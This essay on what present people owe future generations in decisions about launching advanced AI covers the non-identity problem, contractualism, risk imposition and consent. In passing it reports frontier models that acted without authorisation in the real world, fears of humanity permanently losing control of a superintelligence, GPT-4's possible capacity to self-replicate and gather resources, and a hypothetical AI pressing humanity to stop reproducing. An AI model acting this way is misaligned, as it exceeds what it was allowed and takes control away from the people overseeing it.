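# What Is Owed to Future Generations in Decisions About AI Risk

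## The decision and the people it affects

Decisions about dangerous AI raise the question of what people alive now owe to future generations, meaning people not yet born. This is a question of intergenerational justice, the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with duties between people who live at different times. Philosophers have usually approached these duties through saving, natural resources and population policy, often worrying that one generation will leave the next too little. Many of the people who build advanced AI believe it could kill everyone, in which case there would be no next generation. It could also leave later generations living under arrangements they can no longer change.

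The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that present and future people have permanently unequal power over each other. Present people can set back the interests of people born in two hundred years, who can do almost nothing to them in return and have no part in today's politics. Present people also affect whether anyone lives later, how many people do, and who they are.

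### Who decides

AI developers usually make decisions in stages. A company decides whether to train a stronger model, then whether to use it internally, release it, or hold it back until its researchers understand it better. Governments can permit, delay or forbid these steps, but so far they have left most of them to the companies. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) used the release of GPT-5 as his case and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the other eight billion people in the world for permission. Releasing the model was risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

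By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation in the real world, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Yet on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a July letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

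If Marks is right, a company that waits alone may affect who launches first more than when the launch happens. Some firms have also loosened their promises to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

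Amodei's company has also asked for outside control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed giving government the legal power to stop or discourage companies from deploying a model when the danger of catastrophe is significant. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, want an international halt, under a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave current, safe applications available. A long wait by everyone would need a scheme like this. Much of it concerns verification, because the parties do not trust one another.

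### How large the risk is

Estimates of the danger differ widely, partly because people are estimating different things. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication,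 though it removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, this time with extensive access to non-public data. It examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

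Both reviews concern systems that existed in July 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His figure does not contradict METR's, since Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that he too called the risk from existing models low. The figure is one well-placed person's degree of belief, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cautions that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

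Other published estimates include outcomes less severe than extinction. In 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave it 70%. Extinction would kill more than a hundred million times as many people as the survey's 50-death threshold.

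None of these people was estimating what a decision about timing most needs, which is how much the risk would fall if developers waited.

### The Trinity precedent

Scientists have gone ahead once before despite a feared risk to all life. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The consensus was that it probably would not, and three of them studied the problem more closely. Häggström quotes the end of their report, where they judged ignition very unlikely but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental foundations made further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, the year after the test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945.

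The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. Häggström argues that those in charge did not know this when they went ahead. He finds the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI thought the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself, called for further research, and released the model.

The comparison is imperfect, because the physicists had to answer only one question. AI developers release new systems repeatedly, and each may bring a new danger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against accepting that risk anew with every model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

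### Three outcomes and three groups of people

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. *Unknown risks and the collapse of human civilisation* (Akah, 2022) defines existential risk in much the same way and describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification, which shows how broad the second part of that definition is. Only Bostrom's "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop much further. In a "shriek", some advanced form of humanity arises, but only within a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation drifts slowly and irrevocably until the things people now value have almost vanished.

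For decisions about AI it helps to separate three outcomes.

- **Extinction.** Everyone dies and nobody is born afterwards.
- **Survival in a worse or locked-in world.** People go on being born, but into bad conditions, or into a state of values, power or institutions that they can no longer change. Lock-in is the name for such a state. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that without more robust alignment humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, after which "most people could die". The survivors, if there were any, would be in this position.
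- **Success.** The systems do what their makers hoped, and people live longer and better because of them.

These outcomes affect three groups. The first is the roughly eight billion people alive now. They are identifiable individuals, and the decision affects them in the ordinary way. It may kill them, save them, or come too late to help them.

The people who will be born if humanity survives are harder to identify, because the decision partly determines who they are. The philosopher Derek Parfit reasoned that a person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so anything that alters who has children with whom, or when, alters who is born. The European Commission has found that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist without it. Whether superintelligence arrives in one decade or another would presumably affect the identity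 of nearly everyone born afterward. This leads to the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a choice which changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born because of it.

The remaining group is the possible people who will never be born if humanity dies out. Nobody can tell them apart from the previous group beforehand, because whether a possible child is ever born depends on how the launch goes. Debates about pollution or public debt mostly leave this group aside, since there will be future people whatever governments choose. Decisions about AI, however, could determine whether there are any.

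### The launch-or-wait example

This invented case uses simple numbers. Eight billion people are alive now, and 100 billion more will be born later if humanity survives. Launching a superintelligent system now carries a 10% chance of extinction. Waiting 20 years cuts the chance to 2%, but 170,000 people die of ordinary causes each day, so about 1.24 billion of the people now alive die before the launch. If the launch succeeds, everyone then alive and everyone born later gets a long, good life. The example ignores births during the wait.

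| | Launch now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 10% | 2% |
| People now alive who die before the launch | none | 1.24 billion |
| People now alive who get the long good life (expected number) | 7.2 billion | 6.62 billion |
| Later people who are born (expected number) | 90 billion | 98 billion |

An expected number is a count multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of 100 billion later people gives an expected number of 90 billion, although the actual number will be either 100 billion or zero.

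Taken together, people now alive do better if the launch comes at once. About 580 million more of them can expect the long good life, because ordinary deaths over a 20-year wait would outnumber the expected deaths from the extra risk of extinction. But waiting adds 8 billion to the expected number of later people.

The example includes only extinction and success as outcomes, and leaves out the possibility of a locked-in world. It treats the probabilities as known, which they are not, and assumes that everyone can wait and that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. These simplifications leave only a moral disagreement about whose prospects count and how to weigh them.

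### The main moral ideas

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Human extinction is not worse for people who are never born, so people who hold this view usually give the extra 8 billion no weight. In the debate about AI timing, the label often refers more narrowly to a focus on people who already exist, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The weak version doesn't require this comparison. The difference matters most for people born into a locked-in world. If they would not have existed without the launch, only the weak version allows the claim that the launch harmed them.

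On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person. A future with fewer good lives may then be worse, whoever would have lived them. Many longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most in many decisions, reason this way.

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The grounds for rejection are complaints, which are individuals' objections to what a principle or policy does to them. Contractualists typically compare complaints one by one without adding them up. In the example, a man of eighty can object that waiting will almost certainly deprive him of the long good life. A healthy woman of twenty can object that launching now exposes her to a 10% chance of death when waiting would have been much safer for her. The strength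 of her complaint depends partly on whether contractualists judge risks ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by the harms that someone or other may end up suffering.

Constructivists hold that principles of justice are correct because a suitable procedure yields them, not because they match an independent moral order. The best-known procedure is John Rawls's original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose principles of justice.

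The people at the meeting choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they cannot favour their own case. They do not know who they are or, in some versions, when they live. In the launch-or-wait example, each would have to choose a policy without knowing whether they are the man of eighty, the woman of twenty or someone born centuries later. Depending on how the philosopher sets up the meeting, they may also have to allow for the chance that they are never born.

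## Whether people not yet born can be wronged

The woman of twenty and the man of eighty can both complain about the timing of a launch, because both exist whatever anyone decides. Most people born later will exist only because of the decision, and it is hard to see what complaint they could have against a choice without which they would never have lived. This difficulty arises even if humanity is certain to survive. Extinction adds a second difficulty, about people who never exist.

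### The Risky Policy

Parfit described the standard case, which he called the Risky Policy, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. The philosopher Rahul Kumar works from a later version in *Risking Future Generations* (2018). A community must choose between two energy policies, both safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the one that allows a somewhat higher standard of living over the next century but involves burying nuclear waste that will stay radioactive for thousands of years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people born after the leak get an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about forty. Their lives are short but worth living.

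Most people would say that the community acted wrongly, and that it wronged the people who died. The non-identity problem is an argument that it did neither. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, breaks the argument into steps, which run like this for the Risky Policy:

1. An act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she was before, or than she would otherwise have been.
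2. The people who die at forty have lives worth living, and under the safe policy they would never have existed. So the Risky Policy does not leave them worse off, and does not harm them.
3. An act that harms nobody is not wrong.
4. Therefore the community did nothing wrong.

The second premise rests on biology. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, claims that if a person had not been conceived within a month of when he was, he would never have existed. A choice between two policies that affect living standards also affects whom people marry and when they have children. After a century or two, the community would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented. Smaller causes can also change who is born. Parfit notes that the British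 miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.

Parfit contrasts the Risky Policy with a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had done his job, so the technician plainly harmed them. That assumption is questionable because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out, delaying conception by a split second would very probably mean that a different sperm fertilized the egg. Even a trip to check a tank might therefore alter many births over two centuries. But the contrast still isolates the point in dispute. The deaths are equally bad in both cases, and the only difference is whether the victims would have existed without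 the act that killed them.

### The timing of AI

The same reasoning applies to launching a superintelligent system, which would change jobs, incomes, health and migration almost everywhere, and so would change who meets whom and when they have children.

Suppose the probabilities in the launch-or-wait example stay the same, but the bad outcome is lock-in instead of extinction. People in the locked-in world have lives worth living but can never change the institutions that govern them. The developers launch at once, and the launch goes badly. A woman born into that world three hundred years later learns that the developers could have waited. If they had, she would not exist. By the premises above, the developers have not harmed her, and if everyone with a complaint is in her position, they have done nothing wrong.

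The argument does not cover everyone. An infant alive on the day of the launch might spend eighty years in the locked-in world, and since she exists either way, the launch can harm her in the ordinary sense. The same is true of children already conceived. The second premise also fails for anyone whose life is not worth living. Still, if the argument is sound, nearly all of the 100 billion people yet to be born in the example would have no grounds to complain about the launch.

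### Kumar's answer

Contractualists first have to show that they owe justification to future people, who can never reply to them. The permanent inequality of power between generations would rule this out if morality were a bargain for mutual advantage, but Finneron-Burns replies that Scanlon never held that view. She imagines a homeless man with severe disabilities who can neither help nor hurt a passer-by. The passer-by still has reason to treat him in ways he could not reasonably reject, out of respect for his value as a person, and Scanlon explicitly extends this to people not yet born. She also sees no need for trustees to speak for future people, because contractualists work out what anyone could reasonably reject by thinking about that person's position, without asking even their contemporaries. Trustees might suit animals, which cannot assess reasons, but future people will be able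 to do so once they exist.

Kumar then disputes the third premise. In his example, a driver speeds past a parent teaching a young child to ride a bicycle. The car hits nobody, yet Kumar holds that the driver has wronged both of them by exposing them to a serious risk without good reason. On his reading of Scanlon, one person wrongs another by failing to act as the other was entitled to expect. Harm may affect what the wrongdoer owes afterwards, but a person can be wronged without being harmed.

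What a person is entitled to expect depends on general principles, which permit or forbid a type of conduct for anyone in a type of situation. Nobody can know in advance who those people will be, so contractualists test a principle from representative standpoints. A standpoint describes someone's circumstances and the reasons that people in those circumstances typically have, such as wanting security against bodily injury. Kumar defends this approach partly on practical grounds, since a driver could hardly stay within what is permissible if he had to know the psychology and preferences of each person on the road before he could tell what he owed them. The test is ex ante, meaning that the strength of an objection depends on how bad the feared event would be and how likely it is to happen to someone who fits the description.

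Kumar must still show that the buried waste puts someone at risk, and argues that risk, in the sense that matters here, is relative to the evidence a person has. A man can estimate his chance of going bald before fifty by finding out what share of similar men do. Likewise, the risk of dying on a highway is a risk to people who drive on it. Since such claims don't depend on anyone's exact identity, Kumar sees no special obstacle to saying that the waste puts "people who will live in the further future" at risk.

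Kumar tests this on the case of a couple who want a child. Doctors tell them to take a drug for at least six months before conceiving, because otherwise the child may have a genetic mutation associated with severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child without the mutation. Kumar holds that, given the evidence they had, they still put their child at risk and were lucky.

The case shows that good luck does not excuse the parents. But it is also a non-identity case, because six months on the drug would have meant a different child. The parents could therefore offer a defence that does not depend on luck: they knew beforehand that any child they conceived at once would otherwise never have existed. Parfit recognised this difficulty. He imagines a drunk driver who causes someone to lose a leg, an injury that later saves the victim from being conscripted and killed in a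 war. The driver is still to blame, because he could not have known that the injury would save the victim's life. But people who choose the Risky Policy do know, once they understand that it affects who will exist, that it will not be worse for those it later kills.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that might help Kumar. Before the choice, a given person may be no more likely to be born under the risky policy than under the safe one. If so, the risky policy does not improve her chance of existing, and the choosers cannot say beforehand that it does her a favour. The Encyclopedia notes that this reply works for only some non-identity cases. It fails where a person could not have existed under the other choice.

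Kumar relies instead on a further assumption, made in a footnote, that an interest in existing is not among the interests that make up a standpoint. This assumption makes the Risky Policy an easy case. Some people will die at forty if principles allow the policy, while people will live slightly less well for a century if principles forbid it. Someone who would die at forty can reasonably reject principles that allow it.

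Launching AI is harder to judge, because people alive now may gain decades of life from it, not just a slightly higher standard of living. On Kumar's argument, later people would have a complaint, but it might not outweigh those gains.

### Whether existence counts in favour of the choice

Finneron-Burns defends the assumption with three arguments. First, non-existence is not a standpoint, because nobody can occupy it. Second, existence is a precondition for having interests, rather than an interest itself. Third, if people could object to a principle because it prevented their existence, someone could reject any principle, even one that allows people to go for walks, since every act keeps some possible people from being born.

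Her first and third arguments concern people who never come to exist, so they do not show that a person who does exist must ignore that she exists because of the choice. Only the second argument is relevant to that claim, and it is the most contentious of the three, since many people who are glad to be alive think existing is good for them.

Finneron-Burns also argues that even if existence benefits a person, that person could still reject the principle that led to it, just as someone who would profit from owning slaves could reject a principle permitting slavery. Complaints need not be about welfare, and her examples, taken from Scanlon, include unfair treatment and having no control over one's own body. This matters for lock-in because people in a locked-in world might be richer than anyone alive today. Parfit doubts that people much better off than the present generation could have a right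 to an even higher quality of life, but such people might still object that earlier people took away their power to govern themselves.

She also considers the perspective of those making the choice. A community that uses up resources does so for its own gain. It cannot claim to have acted for the sake of the people it will bring into existence, because it does not know who they will be. The same is true of developers who launch early.

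### Standpoints and persons

Critics of Kumar's approach object that a standpoint is only a description, and a description cannot hold a claim against anyone. Kumar agrees that only particular people can be wronged. But he thinks a person has her entitlements because she fits a general description, not because of anything unique to her. The child on the bicycle could demand care from the driver because the child was a person near the road. When someone who fits the description "person living in the further future" is born, she has the entitlement. If nobody ever fits it, Kumar says, the choice was still wrong but wronged no one.

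In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz extends the objection to earlier papers in which Kumar made a similar case. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Boonin. Wilma could take a pill every day for two months and then conceive a sighted boy. She finds this inconvenient, conceives at once, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles, who is happy to be alive. Katz accepts that Wilma acted wrongly from the general standpoints of "parents" and "future children", but he doubts that she wronged Pebbles. Now that Pebbles exists, they have an actual relationship, and Pebbles may reasonably count everything good in her life as a reason to accept what her mother did.

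Katz also thinks that the fact that Pebbles *could* object is not enough to show that Pebbles was wronged. A doctor who cuts open an unconscious patient to save his life acts without his consent, and he could object to that. But she has not wronged him, because saving his life outweighs the objection. One difference between the cases is motive, which Finneron-Burns emphasizes. The doctor cuts for the patient's sake, while Wilma was avoiding an inconvenience. Katz thinks Pebbles could reasonably judge either way, and that Scanlon's theory does not settle which judgement is right.

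In decisions about AI, much of this dispute is about whether the woman in the locked-in world has special standing to resent the developers afterwards, or can only condemn them as any onlooker might. On one reading of Scanlon, however, the dispute also affects whether the developers may go ahead. Katz points out that if contractualism is only about wronging particular people, and anyone born later will have reason to accept the choice, then the choice may be permissible.

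### Blame without regret

Parfit raises a related doubt using a letter to *The Times*. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man wrote in to protest. His mother had been fourteen when he was born, and though his early years had been hard, his life was now well worth living. Parfit suggests that if someone told him his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could answer, "I waive this right." People born because of the Risky Policy might say the same. Parfit adds that not all of them would, so an appeal to their rights may still carry some weight.

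Kumar grants that the people who bear the policy's consequences cannot wholly regret it, because they do not regret being alive. He denies that this makes the policy permissible. Regret concerns what a decision meant, in retrospect, for a particular person's own life, whereas permissibility depends on how the choosers treated the interests of future people as they could describe them at the time. The choosers were willing to risk cutting those people's lives short for small benefits. Kumar compares the moral relationship between people to that between siblings, who have obligations to each other even if they did nothing to create them. The choosers' attitude damaged that relationship, so the people who bear the consequences may blame them for it. He concedes that this blame is less personal than usual, since the choosers had no attitude toward anyone in particular.

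### A duty owed to nobody

Parfit thought it was a mistake to look for a victim. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he compares two women. Any child Sarah has will die at forty of a disease with no earlier effects. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have a child and Clare should wait. Yet if both women go ahead, they treat their actual children in the same way. Parfit concludes that Clare's act must be wrong because of what she could have done for someone else.

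Kumar's method can also distinguish between the two women's cases, because it compares principles with their alternatives. Telling Clare to wait delays her by two months, while telling Sarah to wait means she never has a child. Either way, much depends on what waiting would achieve. Developers resemble Clare if 20 more years of research would make lock-in much less likely, but they are closer to Sarah if the danger would be the same whenever they launched.

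Parfit first explained such cases with an impersonal principle. If the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse, even if they are different people. He later called his reliance on impersonal principles "a bad mistake" and preferred to say that one outcome can be better for people than another even when the people are different. On both views, choosing the Risky Policy is wrong, but neither view identifies anyone whom the choice wrongs.

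Kumar objects that such a duty would be too easy to override. People usually give what they owe to one another priority over their other reasons. If governments owe jobs to living workers but owe a stable climate to nobody in particular, putting the jobs first is no longer obviously a mistake. Similarly, a dying patient could demand a faster AI launch as something owed to her, while the interests of people born in 2300 would count only as a reason to make the world better.

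This is more a reason to hope that Kumar is right about future people than evidence that he is. Parfit denies that the objection to a choice is any weaker when the choice makes nobody worse off. He imagines two medical programmes, each of which would prevent a handicap in 1,000 births a year. One treats women who are already pregnant, and so helps particular children. The other advises women to delay conception, so that different, healthy children are born. He judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and reports that more of the people he knows agree than disagree. Others hold what he calls a Two-Tier View, on which the reasons against a choice still count when it makes nobody worse off, but are weaker. Boonin accepts that choosing the Risky Policy is not wrong, although he admits how implausible this sounds.

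The medical programmes do not answer Kumar's worry, because no living person has a claim against either of them. The principle Parfit uses against Boonin does not answer it either. It says that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other act would be worse for nobody, violate no one's rights and have no other moral flaw. Clare can meet these conditions by waiting two months. In the launch-or-wait example, waiting is worse for most of the 1.24 billion people who would die before the launch, so the principle does not apply. A duty owed to nobody would have to outweigh those people's claims directly, and Kumar expects that it would not.

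## When a risk may be imposed without consent

Anyone who drives to work exposes strangers to a chance of injury without asking them, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the strangers. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) starts from cases like this, in which brakes fail or an electrical appliance short-circuits and starts a fire. Häggström supposes that even crossing a street has a better than one in a million trillion trillion chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and points to the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. So the objection to launching a dangerous AI system cannot simply be that it imposes a risk nobody agreed to.

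A ban on every act that might cause serious harm would forbid nearly everything. D'Alessandro makes this point in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* about the rules engineers might give an AI system. A rule could instead permit any act whose risk falls below a threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary. It also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other everyone. In the launch-or-wait example, a 1% limit on extinction risk would rule out both launching now and launching in 20 years, without giving any reason to prefer the safer date.

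Long-run effects make the difficulty worse. D'Alessandro describes an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that starts from two common beliefs, that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them and that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A walk to the shops can change the timing of a few conceptions, and so help bring into existence people who will suffer and make others suffer. If both beliefs are true, people apparently ought to do as little as possible. D'Alessandro prefers the reply of the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm. As far as anyone can tell, the walk raises nobody's risk, whereas launching a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone raises the risk for most people alive.

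### Before the event or after it

Unruh measures risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Contractualists disagree about whether this is the right measure, and a case in Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* shows why the disagreement matters. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease, and exactly one of them will die without treatment, but nobody can find out who. A pill would remove the danger but give all of them nausea. Curran stipulates that the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of the disease, though far less bad than the disease itself.

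On the ex ante view, the strength of a patient's complaint is the difference between her prospects with the pill and without it. Every patient's prospects are slightly worse with the pill, so there are a million complaints against giving it and none against withholding it. The doctors should withhold it. On the ex post view, the doctors compare the complaints people will have after the outcome is known. Without the pill, somebody dies, and that person's complaint counts in full even though nobody yet knows who it will be. With the pill, a million people can complain of nausea. Contractualists don't add these complaints together, and death is far worse than one person's nausea, so the doctors should give the pill.

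Scanlon originally took the ex post view. He changed his mind partly because of Johann Frick, whose article "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) is the best-known defence of the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's central case. A virus will kill a million children unless someone chooses one of these vaccines for all of them:

- One saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
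- Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.
- The last saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

Ex post contractualists choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg, because some children will almost certainly die under either alternative. Frick objects that this equates taking a small risk on behalf of every child with abandoning 1,000 known children.

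Frick's main argument considers one child at a time. Suppose Ann is the only patient, and that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The paralysing vaccine is then worth 8 to her, and the vaccine with a 0.1% risk of death is worth 9.99 (99.9% of 10), so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child, so Frick concludes that the choice can be justified to each of them. If Ann dies, the people who chose can still say that they did what was best for her, given what they knew. If they had known in advance which 1,000 children would die, they could not have said this to those children.

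Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but rejects it because of another case. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. He will either shoot into the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, cracking the glass, which will permanently disfigure those hostages and lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. A bystander must choose which he does, and if she refuses, all 26 will die. If the bystander can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she must spare Zeta, because nobody else would lose nearly as much.

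Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is where. If the villain shoots into the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, which makes their prospects worth 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.52. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. The harms are the same as before, and the only change is that people know less. Rüger adds that the number of hostages now affects the answer, although contractualists set out to avoid sacrificing one person to spare many others a minor harm.

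With AI, the worry is that developers could benefit from their own ignorance. A company that has not investigated who its system might hurt would face many weak complaints instead of a few strong ones. Frick partly guards against this because he justifies acting in ignorance by appeal to reasonable limits on what people must spend to learn more. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further with an "objective ex ante" view, which discounts complaints only for objective risk, not for ignorance.

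On that view, the hostage in the ordinary box presumably keeps her full complaint, because she was in that box all along. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be like this, since a trained system may already have the goals that will make it dangerous without its developers knowing.

Frick concedes that his view sometimes goes too far. Suppose a miner, Jones, is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because his complaint is stronger than that of anyone facing a 3% risk. With 1,000 other miners, the expected saving rises to 20 lives. Frick thinks that for some number of expected deaths it must be right to let Jones die, and he appeals to non-contractualist principles to justify this. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could defend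 their own view in the same way.

### A risk that everyone shares

A common objection to ex post contractualism is that it is too cautious and would have to forbid air travel, since falling debris will sooner or later injure someone on the ground. Its case against a dangerous AI launch may be weaker than this suggests. Curran points out that risks of catastrophe are not independent between people, which weakens the complaints against imposing those risks.

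If 100 million people each have a separate 0.005% risk of death, about 5,000 of them will die. If they all live or die together, there is a 0.005% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's complaint must then be discounted to match the 0.005% risk, even on the ex post view. Curran uses this result against longtermism, but it also affects the complaints that living people can make against one another.

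In the launch-or-wait example, 1.24 billion people will foreseeably die if the developers wait, and launching now would have given them a 90% chance of the long good life, so their complaints against waiting are close to full strength. Those who object to launching now can cite only eight extra percentage points of risk. The ex ante view gives a similar result, because the eighty-year-old man loses nearly all of a 90% chance if the developers wait, while the twenty-year-old woman loses at most eight points if they don't. If contractualists compare only what individuals now alive stand to gain or lose, both versions favour launching at once.

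One reply is that a failed launch would kill people, whereas waiting would only allow them to die of causes the developers did not create. If causing death is much worse than allowing it, the young woman's complaint becomes stronger, but it would have to count about eleven times as heavily to match the old man's.

Another reply is that people can have complaints that aren't about gains and losses. In Endörfer's example, someone points a six-chambered gun with five bullets in it at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger. This is plainly impermissible, even if the shooter fully compensates anyone they hit. Endörfer explains why using Kumar's distinction between the consequences of a type of conduct and what it means to permit it. People can reject conduct that is unfair or threatens their autonomy, whatever the size of the risk. Imposing a risk of death on people without asking them may be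 conduct of this kind.

### Asking permission

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström sees three differences between the driver and Sam Altman, and he thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint. The taxi passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, for good and ill. The driver also asks the people he would put at risk, which Altman does not do.

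The difference in stakes is less clear than he suggests. Five minutes is a trivial gain, but in the launch-or-wait example people would risk lives to save lives. A closer comparison might be a taxi carrying a dying woman to hospital with a healthy child beside her. The woman might beg the driver to jump, but the child's parents would forbid it.

Informed consent, the standard doctors follow with patients, does not resolve such a conflict. Häggström cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and technological progress stops. Without a veto, some people must bear the consequences of a project they never agreed to, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström still thinks AI companies need some form of collective, democratic consent.

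A veto also requires a default, meaning what happens if someone refuses. In medicine the default is usually to leave the patient alone. In the launch-or-wait example, leaving everyone alone means that 1.24 billion people die before the launch, and they have not consented to that.

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson responds to critics who asked who had given OpenAI the right to release its language models. He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars, and by what right anyone would now take AI away. He also recalls the activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were protecting the future. In his view, they increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels, and their descendants will suffer for it. The printing press could not have killed everyone, so these precedents don't show that releasing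 dangerous AI is permissible, but they do show that refusing a technology can also impose risks on people who have no say.

A strict consent rule has the even stranger consequence that it is wrong to have children. D'Alessandro describes the argument, which the philosophers Shiffrin, Harrison and Singh have defended. The argument is that every child will suffer serious harms during her life, and nobody can get her consent before creating her, so having her breaks the rule. Remaining childless violates nobody's rights, because the child never exists.

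A rule that always required actual consent would condemn a reckless AI launch for what it did to the living, but it would also condemn waiting and letting humanity continue, because the only way to ensure that no future person suffers a harm she did not agree to is to have no future people. D'Alessandro worries that a powerful AI system built to follow such a rule might try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing, or do something worse. Some philosophers accept that having children is wrong, but for everyone else the argument is a reason to doubt that actual consent is always necessary.

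### What can stand in for consent

Parents act without their child's consent, but they can usually expect the child's life to be good, and they stay to look after her. Perhaps it is permissible to impose a risk on people who can expect to gain from it. Endörfer discusses an example from the philosopher Aaron James. Ambulances are allowed to break traffic rules, which makes the streets slightly more dangerous for everyone. But each person has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day, so each has reason to accept the practice without having voted for it.

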